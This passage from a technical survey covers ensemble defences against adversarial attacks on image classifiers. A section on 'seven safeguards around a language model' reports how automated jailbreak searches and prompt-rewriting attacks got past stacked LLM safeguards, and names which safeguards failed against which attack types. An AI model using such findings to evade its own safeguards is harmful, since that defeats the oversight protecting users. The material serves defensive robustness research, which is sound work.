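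This relationship is exact for linear classifiers. Hsu and colleagues show that an l2 attack of size η on a classifier with weights ŵ lowers another classifier's score for the correct class by η · ‖w‖ · cos(w, ŵ), where w is the other classifier's weights. Disagreement can therefore mislead. Two linear classifiers with parallel boundaries can disagree often, because they give different labels to every input between the boundaries. But their weights point the same way, so an attack on one lowers the other's score by the full η · ‖w‖.

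The formula for the loss contains the length of member j's gradient as well as the cosine. Luo and colleagues point out that a white-box attacker can most easily attack the member with the longest gradient, so they try to balance the gradients' lengths as well as spread their directions. Neither property is enough for real networks, because their gradients change between the original input and the adversarial example. A theorem behind the training method TRS shows that dissimilar gradients alone don't prevent transfer, and a member whose gradient is masked can appear dissimilar to the others without being robust.

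Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, use gradients to describe a whole ensemble with one number. Their gradient diversity rating is the share of all directions around an input that lower every member's confidence in the correct class at once, averaged over a test set. For two members whose gradients meet at an angle θ, in radians, the share is

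R = (π − θ) / 2π

Two members with identical gradients have a rating of 0.5, perpendicular gradients give 0.25 and opposite gradients give 0, so a lower rating means more diversity. An ensemble of k members with mutually perpendicular gradients has a rating of 1/2ᵏ. Adam and Speciel expect about the same rating from k independently trained networks. For ensembles of five or more members, they estimate the rating by sampling random directions and measuring the share that harm every member.

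However, an attacker doesn't choose directions at random. Three perpendicular gradients have a rating of only 0.125, but the attacker can easily compute a step that harms all three members equally. If the gradients have the same length, each member loses 1/√3, or 58%, of the confidence it would lose to a step of the same l2 size aimed at it alone. Perpendicular gradients therefore force the attacker to take a larger step for the same effect, but they don't prevent the attack.

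Adam and Speciel trained ensembles of three networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Attacks tended to fool every member on fewer pictures when the ensemble had a lower rating. However, none of the networks had adversarial training, and PGD with larger perturbations succeeded at a high rate whatever the rating.

They also give two examples in which the rating is misleading. In the first, three copies of one adversarially trained network have the worst possible rating, 0.5, while three ordinary networks should have a rating of about 0.125, but the copies may well be harder to fool. In the second, an ensemble has one member per class, and each member always answers with its own class. No attack can fool all of them, and the rating is a perfect 0, but the ensemble is useless.

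### The transfer matrix and joint failure

A transfer matrix records how often attacks on one member also fool the others. The matrix below covers the defender's three specialists, and its numbers are invented. The attacker runs PGD with an l-infinity bound of 8/255 on each specialist in turn. Each entry is the percentage of the resulting pictures that each specialist misclassifies.

| Attack computed on | l-infinity specialist | l2 specialist | l1 specialist |
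|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity specialist | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| l2 specialist | 35 | 70 | 60 |
| l1 specialist | 30 | 40 | 90 |

The diagonal holds the direct attacks, which succeed on 70% of pictures on average. The other entries, where the attack has to transfer, average 45%.

A second invented ensemble has three l-infinity specialists that differ only in their random starting parameters. Each fails on 50% of the attacks aimed at itself and on 40% of those aimed at either of the others, so the gap is 10 points. The three different specialists have a larger gap and so are more diverse by that measure, but the three similar ones are safer against transferred attacks, which succeed 40% of the time instead of 45%. The different specialists have a larger gap because two of them are so easy to fool directly with l-infinity attacks.

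The matrix doesn't determine how often a vote would fail, either. The first row has failure rates of 50%, 45% and 60%. Depending on how these failures overlap, at least two members could be wrong on as few as 27.5% of pictures or as many as 77.5%. To find the actual rate, a defender needs to keep every member's result on every picture. The matrix also covers only attacks on one member at a time, so it needs an extra row for attacks on the combined answer.

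Joint failure can be measured directly from those records. Adam and Speciel start with test pictures that every member labels correctly, and count the share on which an attack makes all members give the same wrong label. Write A(E) for this share and A(fᵢ) for the attack's success rate on member i. Their collaboration rating compares the joint rate with the product of the individual rates:

CR = A(E) / ( A(f₁) · A(f₂) · … · A(fₖ) )

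The rating should be near 1 if adversarial examples are scattered at random, and a higher value means that the members share more weaknesses. Three members that fail on the same 30% of pictures score 0.3 / 0.027, or about 11. Three that fail on the same 90% score only 1.23, close to the value for independent members, because the product of their individual failure rates is already high. The rating can therefore only be interpreted alongside the failure rates. The joint failure rate also understates how often a voting ensemble can fail, because a vote among three can fail when only two members are wrong.

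### Low transfer between weak members

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether reducing transfer is enough to make an ensemble robust. For each member, they divide all the allowed perturbations of a clean image into a secure set, on which the member gives the right label, and an insecure set, on which it doesn't.

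With two members, every attacked picture belongs to one of four groups: both members are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, or both are wrong. If both are right, the average of their outputs is also right. If only one is right, the ensemble usually gives the more confident member's answer. The ensemble's insecure set therefore lies inside the union of the members' insecure sets, and may be larger than their overlap. Shrinking the overlap doesn't help with pictures that only the more confident member gets wrong.

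They compared their own training method with ADP, which pushes apart the probabilities that members give to wrong classes. Both ensembles had two members, were trained on CIFAR-10, and faced 20-step PGD at 8/255. When one member is attacked, the other is more accurate by some number of percentage points. The transfer gap in the table is the sum of these differences over attacks on each member, so a larger gap means less transfer.

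| Percent of pictures, except the gap | ADP | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble right | 42.9 | 45.5 |
| First member right when attacked directly | 31.0 | 41.7 |
| Second member right when attacked directly | 33.1 | 41.4 |
| Both members right | 25.7 | 39.9 |
| One member right | 24.8 | 10.7 |
| Both members wrong | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Transfer gap (points) | 59.3 | 33.7 |

Attacks transferred much less between the ADP members, but the ADP ensemble was less robust. Both members were wrong on the same share of pictures in each ensemble, about half. On the other half, ADP's members often disagreed, and when they did, the average followed the wrong member about three times in ten. Adversarially training the whole ensemble as one model gave the least transfer of all, with a gap of 65.5, but both members were right on only 24.0% of pictures.

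Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble can't be secure against white-box attacks unless its members resist direct attacks. They observed this with a few training methods on one dataset. In principle, voting could protect an ensemble of weak members, for example if it had three that failed on entirely separate pictures, but this doesn't show how to train such members.

Their method follows from the four groups. They train each member to label its own adversarial examples correctly. If the other member also labels one of these examples correctly, they reinforce that answer. If not, they train the other member to spread its probability evenly over all classes, so that its mistake has little influence on the average. An ensemble of three ResNets trained this way was 48.6% accurate under 250-step PGD, compared with 41.4% for one adversarially trained network.

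On a sample of 1,000 pictures, AutoAttack reduced the same ensemble's accuracy to 20.8% and the single network's to 16.1%. PGD had missed about a third of the ensemble's failures. The shares in the table also come from PGD, so a stronger attack would probably move many pictures out of the "both right" group.

### Seven safeguards around a language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, examined how far such measurements depend on the attack. They studied the safeguards that developers place around a language model to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Developers often stack several safeguards for the same reason others use an ensemble of classifiers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The setting differs in that the prompts aren't limited to small perturbations, and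 the combination rule is stricter than a vote because any single safeguard can block a request.

Their stack had seven members:

- a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable
- a simple statistic that looks for unusual tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers
- two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations at an early and a middle layer
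- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator that runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority result

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. It was chosen because it refuses relatively little, and measuring whether safeguards fail together requires some attacks to succeed. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search looked for wording that would get past a given safeguard. The search was run three times with different random seeds, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

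For two safeguards that see the same input and fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two members that each fail 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 9% + 10.5% = 19.5% of inputs. People who multiply failure rates assume that ρ is zero.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers confuse three quantities. Behaviour-level co-vulnerability measures whether attackers can get the same harmful requests past two safeguards when they tailor a prompt to each. Prompt-level co-failure measures whether one prompt gets past both, and is the only one of the three that fits the formula. The assembled-stack residual is how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds. For the image defender, these correspond, in order, to comparing the direct attacks on two specialists, comparing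 two entries in the same row of a transfer matrix, and attacking the combined answer.

Under tailored attacks, the 15 pairs of safeguards (out of 21) that do not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, mostly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, which is less than the variation of up to 0.094 between the three estimates of the baseline. The high correlations therefore don't necessarily mean that the safeguards share a large weakness. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how easy each request was, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

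The safeguards still tended to fail together, but the experiment can't show that similarities between particular safeguards caused this. The same problem probably affects image ensembles, since some pictures are hard for every classifier. A defender can check for it by attacking one member twice from different random starts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, taken from all the searches. The improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 only because neither blocked any prompts. Without the guard, safeguards failed on 71.7% of prompts aimed at them and on 69.5% of prompts aimed at something else. Four of the seven safeguards were doing almost nothing, so these similar rates don't show that attacks transfer almost perfectly, as they would normally suggest in a transfer matrix. Alotaibi and Ahmed could tell this because they had also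 tested the unprotected model on the same prompts.

An attack on a stack of the six safeguards other than the guard succeeded on 57.3% of attempts. If the stack had failed only on requests where all six had failed separately, the rate would have been 47.3%. The best of the six alone let through 64.7%, so stacking helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. None of four pairs attacked as small stacks did better than its stronger member alone.

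Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attack search could explain much of it. Each attack on the unprotected model succeeded on about 74% of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62, two separate runs would both succeed on only about 67%. This seven-point difference arises without any safeguards and is about as large as the seven to nine points by which the predictions for the pairs were too low. Under either explanation, a defender shouldn't estimate a stack's strength by combining separate tests.

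Interactions are much clearer for harmless prompts, where no search takes place. For 60 of 100 harmless prompts, at least one member refused when tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no member had refused alone.

The guard model was by far the strongest safeguard, cutting the search's success rate from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. This attack tested about a thirtieth as many candidates and succeeded on only 22% of attempts against the unprotected model, but it still succeeded on 19% with the guard in place. The improbable-text filter's performance depended even more on the type of attack. It blocked all of 100 prompts that contained unnatural text and none of 100 fluent ones.

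The results also changed when the target was Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that refuses much more readily than Vicuna. On the same prompts, the aggregator reduced the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but it did not help on Llama-2, where the rate was 17% with the aggregator and 15% without it. Attacks on Llama-2 succeeded so rarely that the baseline correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, which was too unstable to compare safeguards against.

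Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that diversity depends jointly on the stack, the adversary and the target, and that an estimate made with a weak adversary is only an upper bound on diversity. This fits the results of their second attack, which gave correlations of only 0.03 to 0.33 for the same fifteen pairs. Their conclusions are sensible, though they don't prove them. The guard model shows that an attack can be weak against most members and strong against one.

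The study tested only two small models on 100 requests, using single prompts instead of conversations. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, but replacing its labels with a person's on several hundred answers didn't change the main result. The method also can't assess very strong safeguards. For example, the guard's correlations with the others were close to zero simply because it almost never failed against the first attack.

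### What to report with a diversity figure

A diversity figure should be reported with details of the attack used to measure it, including the perturbation type, the bound, the number of steps and the model on which the attacker computed the perturbation. It should also be reported with each member's accuracy under direct attack, because weak members can appear diverse on almost every measure in this section. The rule for combining the members' answers should be included too, since an image on which the members disagree may leave a vote correct but make an average wrong.

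Alotaibi and Ahmed would add the correlation between repeated runs of the same attack and a result for the assembled system. In the running example, a correlation of 0.4 between the specialists' failures is of little use unless the defender adds that the pictures came from 100-step PGD on the averaged output at 8/255, that the specialists fail on 50%, 70% and 90% of direct attacks, and that two attacks on the same specialist have a correlation of 0.6.

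A defender who can make only one of these measurements should attack the ensemble as a whole, because none of the others can replace that test.

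## Training the members to fail on different inputs

Choosing members from a pool works only if the pool already contains robust models that fail on different pictures. A defender who trains the ensemble can try to create such models by adding a loss term that rewards differences between members. Four methods from 2019 to 2021 do this, but none of them, in its basic form, trains a member on adversarial examples made against that member, so they reduce transfer more than they protect each member from direct attack.

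### Spreading out the wrong answers

On a clean picture, all members should give the correct class the highest probability, but they can differ in how they divide the rest among the wrong classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) trains members to divide it differently, a method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). If an attack pushes one member from "dog" towards "cat", a member whose second most probable class is "truck" should be less likely to shift the same way.

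For each training picture, ADP takes each member's class probabilities, deletes the entry for the correct class and scales the rest to length 1. The resulting vectors are the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity is

ED = det(MᵀM)

ED is the squared volume that the vectors span, which is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are identical. If one of two members gives all its remaining probability to "cat" and the other gives all of its to "truck", ED is 1. If the second member instead splits its remaining probability evenly between the two classes, ED is 0.5.

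The members train together on the loss

Σₖ L(Fₖ, y) − α · H(F) − β · log(ED)

where Fₖ is the prediction of member k, F is the average prediction and H is its entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. The entropy term is necessary because ED depends only on how a member divides the remaining probability, and the classification loss pushes that remainder towards zero. Pang and colleagues prove that if α is 0, the best solution is for every member to give the correct class a probability of 1, as if there were no diversity term. With both terms, three members and ten classes, each member ideally gives its remainder to three wrong classes of its own. These can change from picture to picture, which is why the method is called adaptive.

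The ADP experiments used ensembles of three ResNet-20s, which are small image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Under a white-box PGD attack with 10 steps, ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% at an l-infinity bound of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. At 0.01, the entropy term alone raised accuracy to 43.2%, which was most of the gain. Diversity may still have helped, because the entropy term alone also made the members' wrong answers more varied.

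These bounds are about one-third and two-thirds of the usual 8/255, and ten steps is a short attack. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attacked ADP with 50 steps and five random starts, which reduced its accuracy to only 9.3% at a bound of 0.01. ADP's white-box gain was therefore mostly against weak attacks.

ADP works better as an addition to adversarial training. In Pang and colleagues' tests with a perturbation size of 0.02, an ensemble with PGD adversarial training was 32.8% accurate under PGD attack, and adding ADP raised this to 36.2%. ADP helped less on CIFAR-100, where each wrong class has a much smaller share of the probability for ADP to rearrange.

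### Turning the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi try to separate the directions in which the members are vulnerable. They would like to lower the largest cosine similarity between any two members' loss gradients, but a maximum responds to only one pair at a time and is slow to minimise. They replace it with a smooth approximation, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

GAL = log Σₐ﹤ᵦ exp( CS(∇Jₐ, ∇Jᵦ) )

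The sum covers every pair of members. The full training loss is the members' average classification loss plus λ · GAL, with λ set to 0.5. Training pushes hardest to separate the most similar pair, but it also pushes on the others. If three members have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the first pair receives 54% of the pressure to separate, and the others receive 24% and 22%.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, Diversity Training, needs two adjustments. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero and passes back no gradient when its input is negative. This leaves so many zeros in the gradients that GAL has few nonzero values to use, so they replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They also train on noisy copies of the pictures, so that the members' gradients differ around each picture as well as at the picture itself.

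All the robustness tests of GAL used transferred attacks. The attacker knew the training data and the architecture, and trained a separate ensemble of the same size as a surrogate. With five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation bound of 0.03, an ordinary ensemble was 8.6% accurate under the most successful of five attacks, while the GAL ensemble was 50.0% accurate. At a bound of 0.09, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%.

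Ensemble adversarial training alone reached 65.9% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03, and adding GAL raised this to 71.3%. The two therefore complement each other against transferred attacks, but GAL was the weaker method.

The gain against white-box attacks is small. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a GAL ensemble of three models was 9.3% accurate at a perturbation size of 0.01, the same as ADP. Attacks also transferred unevenly between its members, with over 80% transferring between the first two.

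### Training each member to resist the others' weaknesses

Yang and colleagues' method, DVERGE, is based on the theory that classifiers learn non-robust features from their training pictures. These are patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person and change easily under small perturbations. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so an attack that exploits them in one network often works on another.

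DVERGE extracts these features from one member and trains the others not to rely on them:

1. The trainer picks two pictures at random, for example a truck (the source, xₛ) and a frog (the target, x), and one layer l of the network.
2. A PGD search changes the truck by at most ε until its values at layer l in member j are as close as possible to the frog's.
3. The result still looks like a truck to a person, but member j tends to label it "frog".
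4. The other members train on this picture with the label "truck".

In symbols, the search and the loss for member i are

x′ⱼ = argmin over z of ‖fⱼˡ(z) − fⱼˡ(x)‖², with ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

Σⱼ≠ᵢ L(fᵢ, x′ⱼ, yₛ)

where fⱼˡ is the output of layer l in member j and yₛ is the source's label. An earlier version of the loss rewarded member i for getting the target label wrong, but that reward has no upper limit and could make training unstable. The final version asks for the correct source label instead. It has no separate term for clean pictures, because the altered truck is so close to the original.

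DVERGE lets each member keep its own non-robust features as long as it avoids those that fool the other members, so clean accuracy stays higher than with adversarial training. In a DVERGE ensemble of three, 3–6% of successful attacks on one member also fooled another with perturbations of size 0.03, compared with 60–70% for ADP.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ensembles of three ResNet-20s, averaged over three runs, and their training time on a single GPU. The transferred attacks came from ordinary ensembles, and a picture counts as correct only if the defence labels all 30 attacked versions correctly. The white-box attack is 50-step PGD.

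| Training | Clean | Transferred, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.0 |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 2.0 |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 7.5 |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% | 10.5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 11.5 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% | – |

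DVERGE withstands white-box attacks better than ADP and GAL at a perturbation size of 0.01, but hardly any of this advantage remains at 0.03, which is close to the usual bound. Adversarial training took only an hour longer and gave far more robustness in every test. The best argument for using DVERGE alone is that its clean accuracy is 14 points higher than adversarial training's, which could matter to a defender who expects few attacks and can keep the parameters secret.

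DVERGE's accuracy against transferred attacks depends on the attacker not knowing the method. When the attacker's surrogates were also DVERGE ensembles, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8%. GAL's fell from 39.8% to 13.8% in the same kind of test.

Compared with adversarial training alone, DVERGE combined with adversarial training scored 4.2 points higher on clean pictures and 2.1 points higher against transferred attacks, but 4.1 points lower against white-box attacks at 0.03. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capacity, since a network that learns varied non-robust features has less room for robust ones. With eight members, the white-box drop grew to about eight points. DVERGE's training loss has one term for every other member, so it counts for more in a larger ensemble unless the trainer reduces its weight.

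More members do help DVERGE when it is used alone. Going from three members to eight raised its accuracy at 0.03 from 51.0% to 65.0% against transferred attacks, and from 2.2% to 10.7% in the white-box test. But attacks can still transfer often between some pairs of members. In an ensemble of five trained with a search bound of 0.07, 79% of attacks on the second member fooled the fourth.

The results for different layers also show that low transfer between members is not enough to make an ensemble robust. Using only the network's output layer gave less transfer between members than using an early layer, but the ensemble was less accurate against attacks transferred from outside it (37.3% compared with 50.7%). Members trained with early layers were individually harder to fool, which seems to have mattered more than low transfer.

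Training time varies with the set-up. Pang and colleagues measured an increase of around 10% for ADP, but in the comparison above ADP doubled the training time.

### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

A gradient describes how the loss changes at one point, but an attacker moves away from that point. Let u and v be changes to two pixels, and suppose they raise one model's loss by u and another's by v + 10u². The two gradients are perpendicular on the clean picture, where u and v are both 0. An attacker who follows the first model's gradient to u = 0.5 raises the first loss by 0.5 and the second by 2.5. If the second loss rose by v + 0.1u² instead, the same step would raise it by only 0.025. The second model's gradient on the clean picture is the same in both cases, but as u grows it turns much faster with 10u² than with 0.1u².

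Two models' gradients can even be perpendicular almost everywhere without preventing transfer. Suppose two people are walking north-east across a city of square blocks. Whenever one walks a block north, the other walks a block east, and then they swap. They always walk at right angles, but they meet after every two blocks. If their routes are the decision boundaries of two models, a perturbation large enough to cross one will usually cross the other too. Perpendicular gradients can keep the boundaries apart only if the boundaries are smoother, without such frequent sharp turns.

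*TRS* (2021) turns this into a theorem. Its measure of smoothness is β, a limit on how much the gradient can change per unit of distance, so a smaller β means a smoother model. For a targeted attack with an l2 bound of ε, the probability that it fools both models is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean inputs, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model gives to the attacker's target label on a clean input. B is the greatest length of either gradient, and S is the largest cosine between the two gradients at any input. Making the gradients perpendicular only on the training pictures therefore doesn't make S zero.

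The proof uses the angle θ between the gradients. No perturbation can be at an angle of less than θ/2 to both, so for at least one model, the perturbation's component along the gradient is at most cos(θ/2) = √((1 + S)/2) of its length. The βε² term allows for the gradients changing direction along the perturbation. If the resulting change is too small to move that model from the correct label to the target, the attack can succeed only on inputs where the model's loss was already high. The average clean loss limits how common those inputs are.

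The bound can be low mainly because both models are hard to attack, with diversity contributing relatively little. As an invented example, let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be 0.1, ℓ be 5, B be 2, ε be 0.5 and β be 2. The bound is 8.0% with identical gradients (S = 1) and 7.2% with perpendicular gradients (S = 0). Halving B while keeping the gradients identical lowers the bound to 5.7%. Raising β to 12 with perpendicular gradients raises it to 68%.

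*TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer, which implies that smooth models with similar gradients must share some adversarial examples. The two bounds get closer as the models become smoother, so gradient similarity predicts transfer better for smoother models.

The training method, transferability reduced smooth (TRS), adds two terms for each pair of members to the average classification loss:

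λₐ · |CS(∇ℓᵢ, ∇ℓⱼ)| + λᵦ · max over x̂ near x of ( ‖∇ℓᵢ(x̂)‖ + ‖∇ℓⱼ(x̂)‖ )

The first term pushes the gradients towards being perpendicular. It uses the absolute value of the cosine because a cosine of −1 would make the members contradict each other. The second term uses PGD to find a nearby point where the gradients are longest and trains the members to shorten them there. This search resembles the one in adversarial training, but it maximises gradient length instead of loss. Gradient length is a substitute for β, which is difficult to control directly.

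The white-box results on CIFAR-10 include versions of TRS with parts removed. The PGD attack has 50 steps.

| Training | FGSM, 0.02 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS without the smoothness term | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS with gradients shortened only at x | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

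Without the smoothness term, the ensemble did better than full TRS under FGSM but failed completely under PGD. A defender who tested only with a single-step attack such as FGSM would have chosen the worse model. Reducing the size of the gradients only at the training images helped a little, but matching full TRS also required searching around those images. In a separate ablation, the smoothness term contributed slightly more than the gradient-similarity term, though removing either made the ensemble less robust.

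The 2026 paper on AdROD, an ensemble defence for object detection, similarly found that neither diversity in the members' weights nor diversity in their functions was sufficient on its own.

TRS improved on DVERGE under white-box PGD and under transferred attacks with large perturbations. At a perturbation size of 0.06, it was over 25% accurate against transferred attacks, while no other ensemble in the comparison reached 6%. But its white-box accuracy of 15.1% at 0.02 is far below the 59.2% that an adversarially trained ensemble reached in Yang and colleagues' very similar test. TRS is also slow to train. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 1,292 seconds, compared with 350 for DVERGE, 139 for GAL and 33 for ADP. The full 200 passes would take about 72 hours for TRS and 19 for DVERGE on the same processor.

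### Training for the deciding vote

Another approach is to identify inputs on which one more correct member would change the ensemble's answer. Deng and Mu prove in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, an ensemble makes fewer errors than a single network on a set of difficult examples. This suggests that joint training should help most on inputs near the decision boundary, where a single model is unreliable and another member can correct it.

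*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea in a method called collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT). The ensemble usually has three members. When two disagree about a picture, the third is likely to decide the answer, so the third member's training gives that picture more weight. If the other two are both right or both wrong, the third has less influence.

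CEAT computes adversarial examples against the averaged output of the ensemble and trains every member on them. For member a, with the other two called b and c, it adds this penalty to the classification loss:

μ · exp( μ · |h_b(x′) − h_c(x′)| ) · ‖fₐ(x′) − fₐ(x)‖²

Here h is the probability that a member gives the correct class, and fₐ is member a's full set of probabilities. The last factor penalises member a for changing its prediction between the clean picture x and the attacked picture x′. With μ = 5, the exponential is 33 if b and c give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, but only 1.6 if they give it 0.6 and 0.5. A similar term with its own weight, λ, brings predictions on clean pictures closer to the correct label. Li and colleagues first tried a simple rule that depended on whether b and c were right or wrong, but training was slow because the penalty switched on and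 off abruptly.

Unlike the earlier methods, CEAT doesn't reward members for being different. It trains each member to be right where the others are divided.

Li and colleagues compared it with adversarially trained versions of the four earlier methods. Each ensemble had three ResNet-20s, and the bound was 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
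| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| CEAT | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

Adversarial training lets even ADP and GAL resist more than a third of white-box attacks at a bound where they otherwise fail completely. FASTEN, CEAT's closest rival, reached 47.7% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, CEAT reached 27.7% and FASTEN 22.3%.

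However, the weighting by disagreement accounts for little of CEAT's lead. Without any of the added terms, the same ensemble was 56.4% accurate under PGD, above every other method in the comparison. Adding the penalties without the exponential weights raised this to 58.4%, and the weights added another 0.8 points. Most of the advantage must come from the basic training method, in which each member has its own optimiser and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble. ADP, GAL and TRS used one shared optimiser, a different learning rate and more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of their diversity terms.

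That basic recipe also scored about eight points higher than the adversarially trained ensemble in Yang and colleagues' experiments, on clean images and under PGD at almost the same bound, even though both ensembles used three ResNet-20s. Differences in training set-up can therefore be as large as the gains claimed for new diversity methods.

Raising μ improved accuracy under PGD but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack, so a defender should not tune μ with PGD alone. CEAT's penalties still seem useful when added to other methods, since they raised AutoAttack accuracy from 36.1% to 43.0% for ADP and from 44.3% to 47.3% for DVERGE. Changing the members helped less. Three networks of different depths reached 52.8%, and four identical ones reached 53.2%.

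### Giving the members different features

Members can also differ because each sees only part of the input. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (RESSAP) for two-class problems such as fraud detection. RESSAP is designed to make a decision-based attacker, who sees only labels, need more queries to find an input that evades the ensemble.

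RESSAP starts with an existing classifier and gives each feature, such as the size of a transaction, two scores. The first measures how much accuracy falls when the feature's values are shuffled between records, and the second measures how little accuracy changes when a small amount of random noise is added to the feature. RESSAP uses the sum of these scores to choose several subsets of features. It then trains one member on each subset, adds noisy data to the training set, and answers each query with a random selection of members.

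The combined score equals 1 plus a feature's share of total importance minus its share of total sensitivity to noise. Its weakness is that a feature with 30% of the importance and 30% of the sensitivity scores 1, the same as a feature that the classifier ignores. Resistance to random noise also doesn't guarantee resistance to a change that an attacker chooses.

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues report better robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, but they tested only on synthetic data. Their threat model is also much weaker than the one used in the white-box tests on CIFAR-10. An attacker who could compute gradients through all the members could look for one change to the input that fools most of the possible selections, and the random choice would then offer much less protection.

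## Detecting an attacked input from disagreement among the members

If an attack fools only some members, the members' answers differ, and the defender can notice this without knowing the correct label. Disagreement could therefore reveal an attack even when the ensemble can't label the picture correctly.

The defender runs every member on the input and combines their answers into a disagreement score, such as the prediction variance or the number of members that vote against the most popular label. To set a threshold, the defender scores clean pictures that the members didn't train on. With 10,000 such pictures and a tolerable false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th highest score. The defender then refuses to label any input that scores above the threshold, or passes it to a person. None of this requires attacked pictures, which helps when the defender doesn't know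 which attack to expect.

Counting votes gives a coarse score, because three members can only agree, split two to one or give three different labels. If 8% of clean pictures cause a split, the defender must either flag every split and accept an 8% false alarm rate or flag only the three-way splits.

### Training members to disagree on unusual inputs

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, train members to label clean pictures correctly but to disagree on noisy ones. For N members, the loss is

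−(1/N) · Σₙ log pₙ(y | x) + λ · (average over all pairs of pₙ(x̃) · pₘ(x̃))

Here pₙ is the vector of class probabilities from member n, x̃ is the picture x with random noise added, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The dot product pₙ(x̃) · pₘ(x̃) is 1 if both members give all their probability to the same class, and 0 if no class gets probability from both. The penalty applies even when the members agree on the correct label, so they learn to respond differently from each other as soon as a picture departs from the training data.

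Each member ranks the labels for an input, starting from 0 for the most likely. The disagreement score is the lowest total rank that any label receives. Suppose four of five members put "ship" first and the fifth puts it third. Its total is 2, below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 5, so the ensemble accepts the picture. If two members had put "ship" fifth and the other three had put it first, its total would be 8, and the ensemble would flag the picture unless another label had a total of 5 or less.

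The table gives results for an ensemble of five members on CIFAR-10. The black-box attacker had the training data but not the parameters, and the oblivious attacker didn't know about the defence. All the attackers tried to cause a wrong label, but none tried to avoid detection. The basic iterative method repeats small FGSM steps, much like PGD. The last column follows from the accuracy that Bagnall and colleagues report on accepted pictures.

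| Attack | Attacker | Flagged | Wrong label and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Basic iterative | White-box | 48.8% | 50% |
| Basic iterative | Black-box | 49.2% | 47% |
| DeepFool | White-box | 42.6% | 35% |
| DeepFool | Black-box | 36.2% | 20% |
| Carlini-Wagner | White-box | 68.1% | 30% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Black-box | 63.6% | 34% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Oblivious | 6.4% | 47% |

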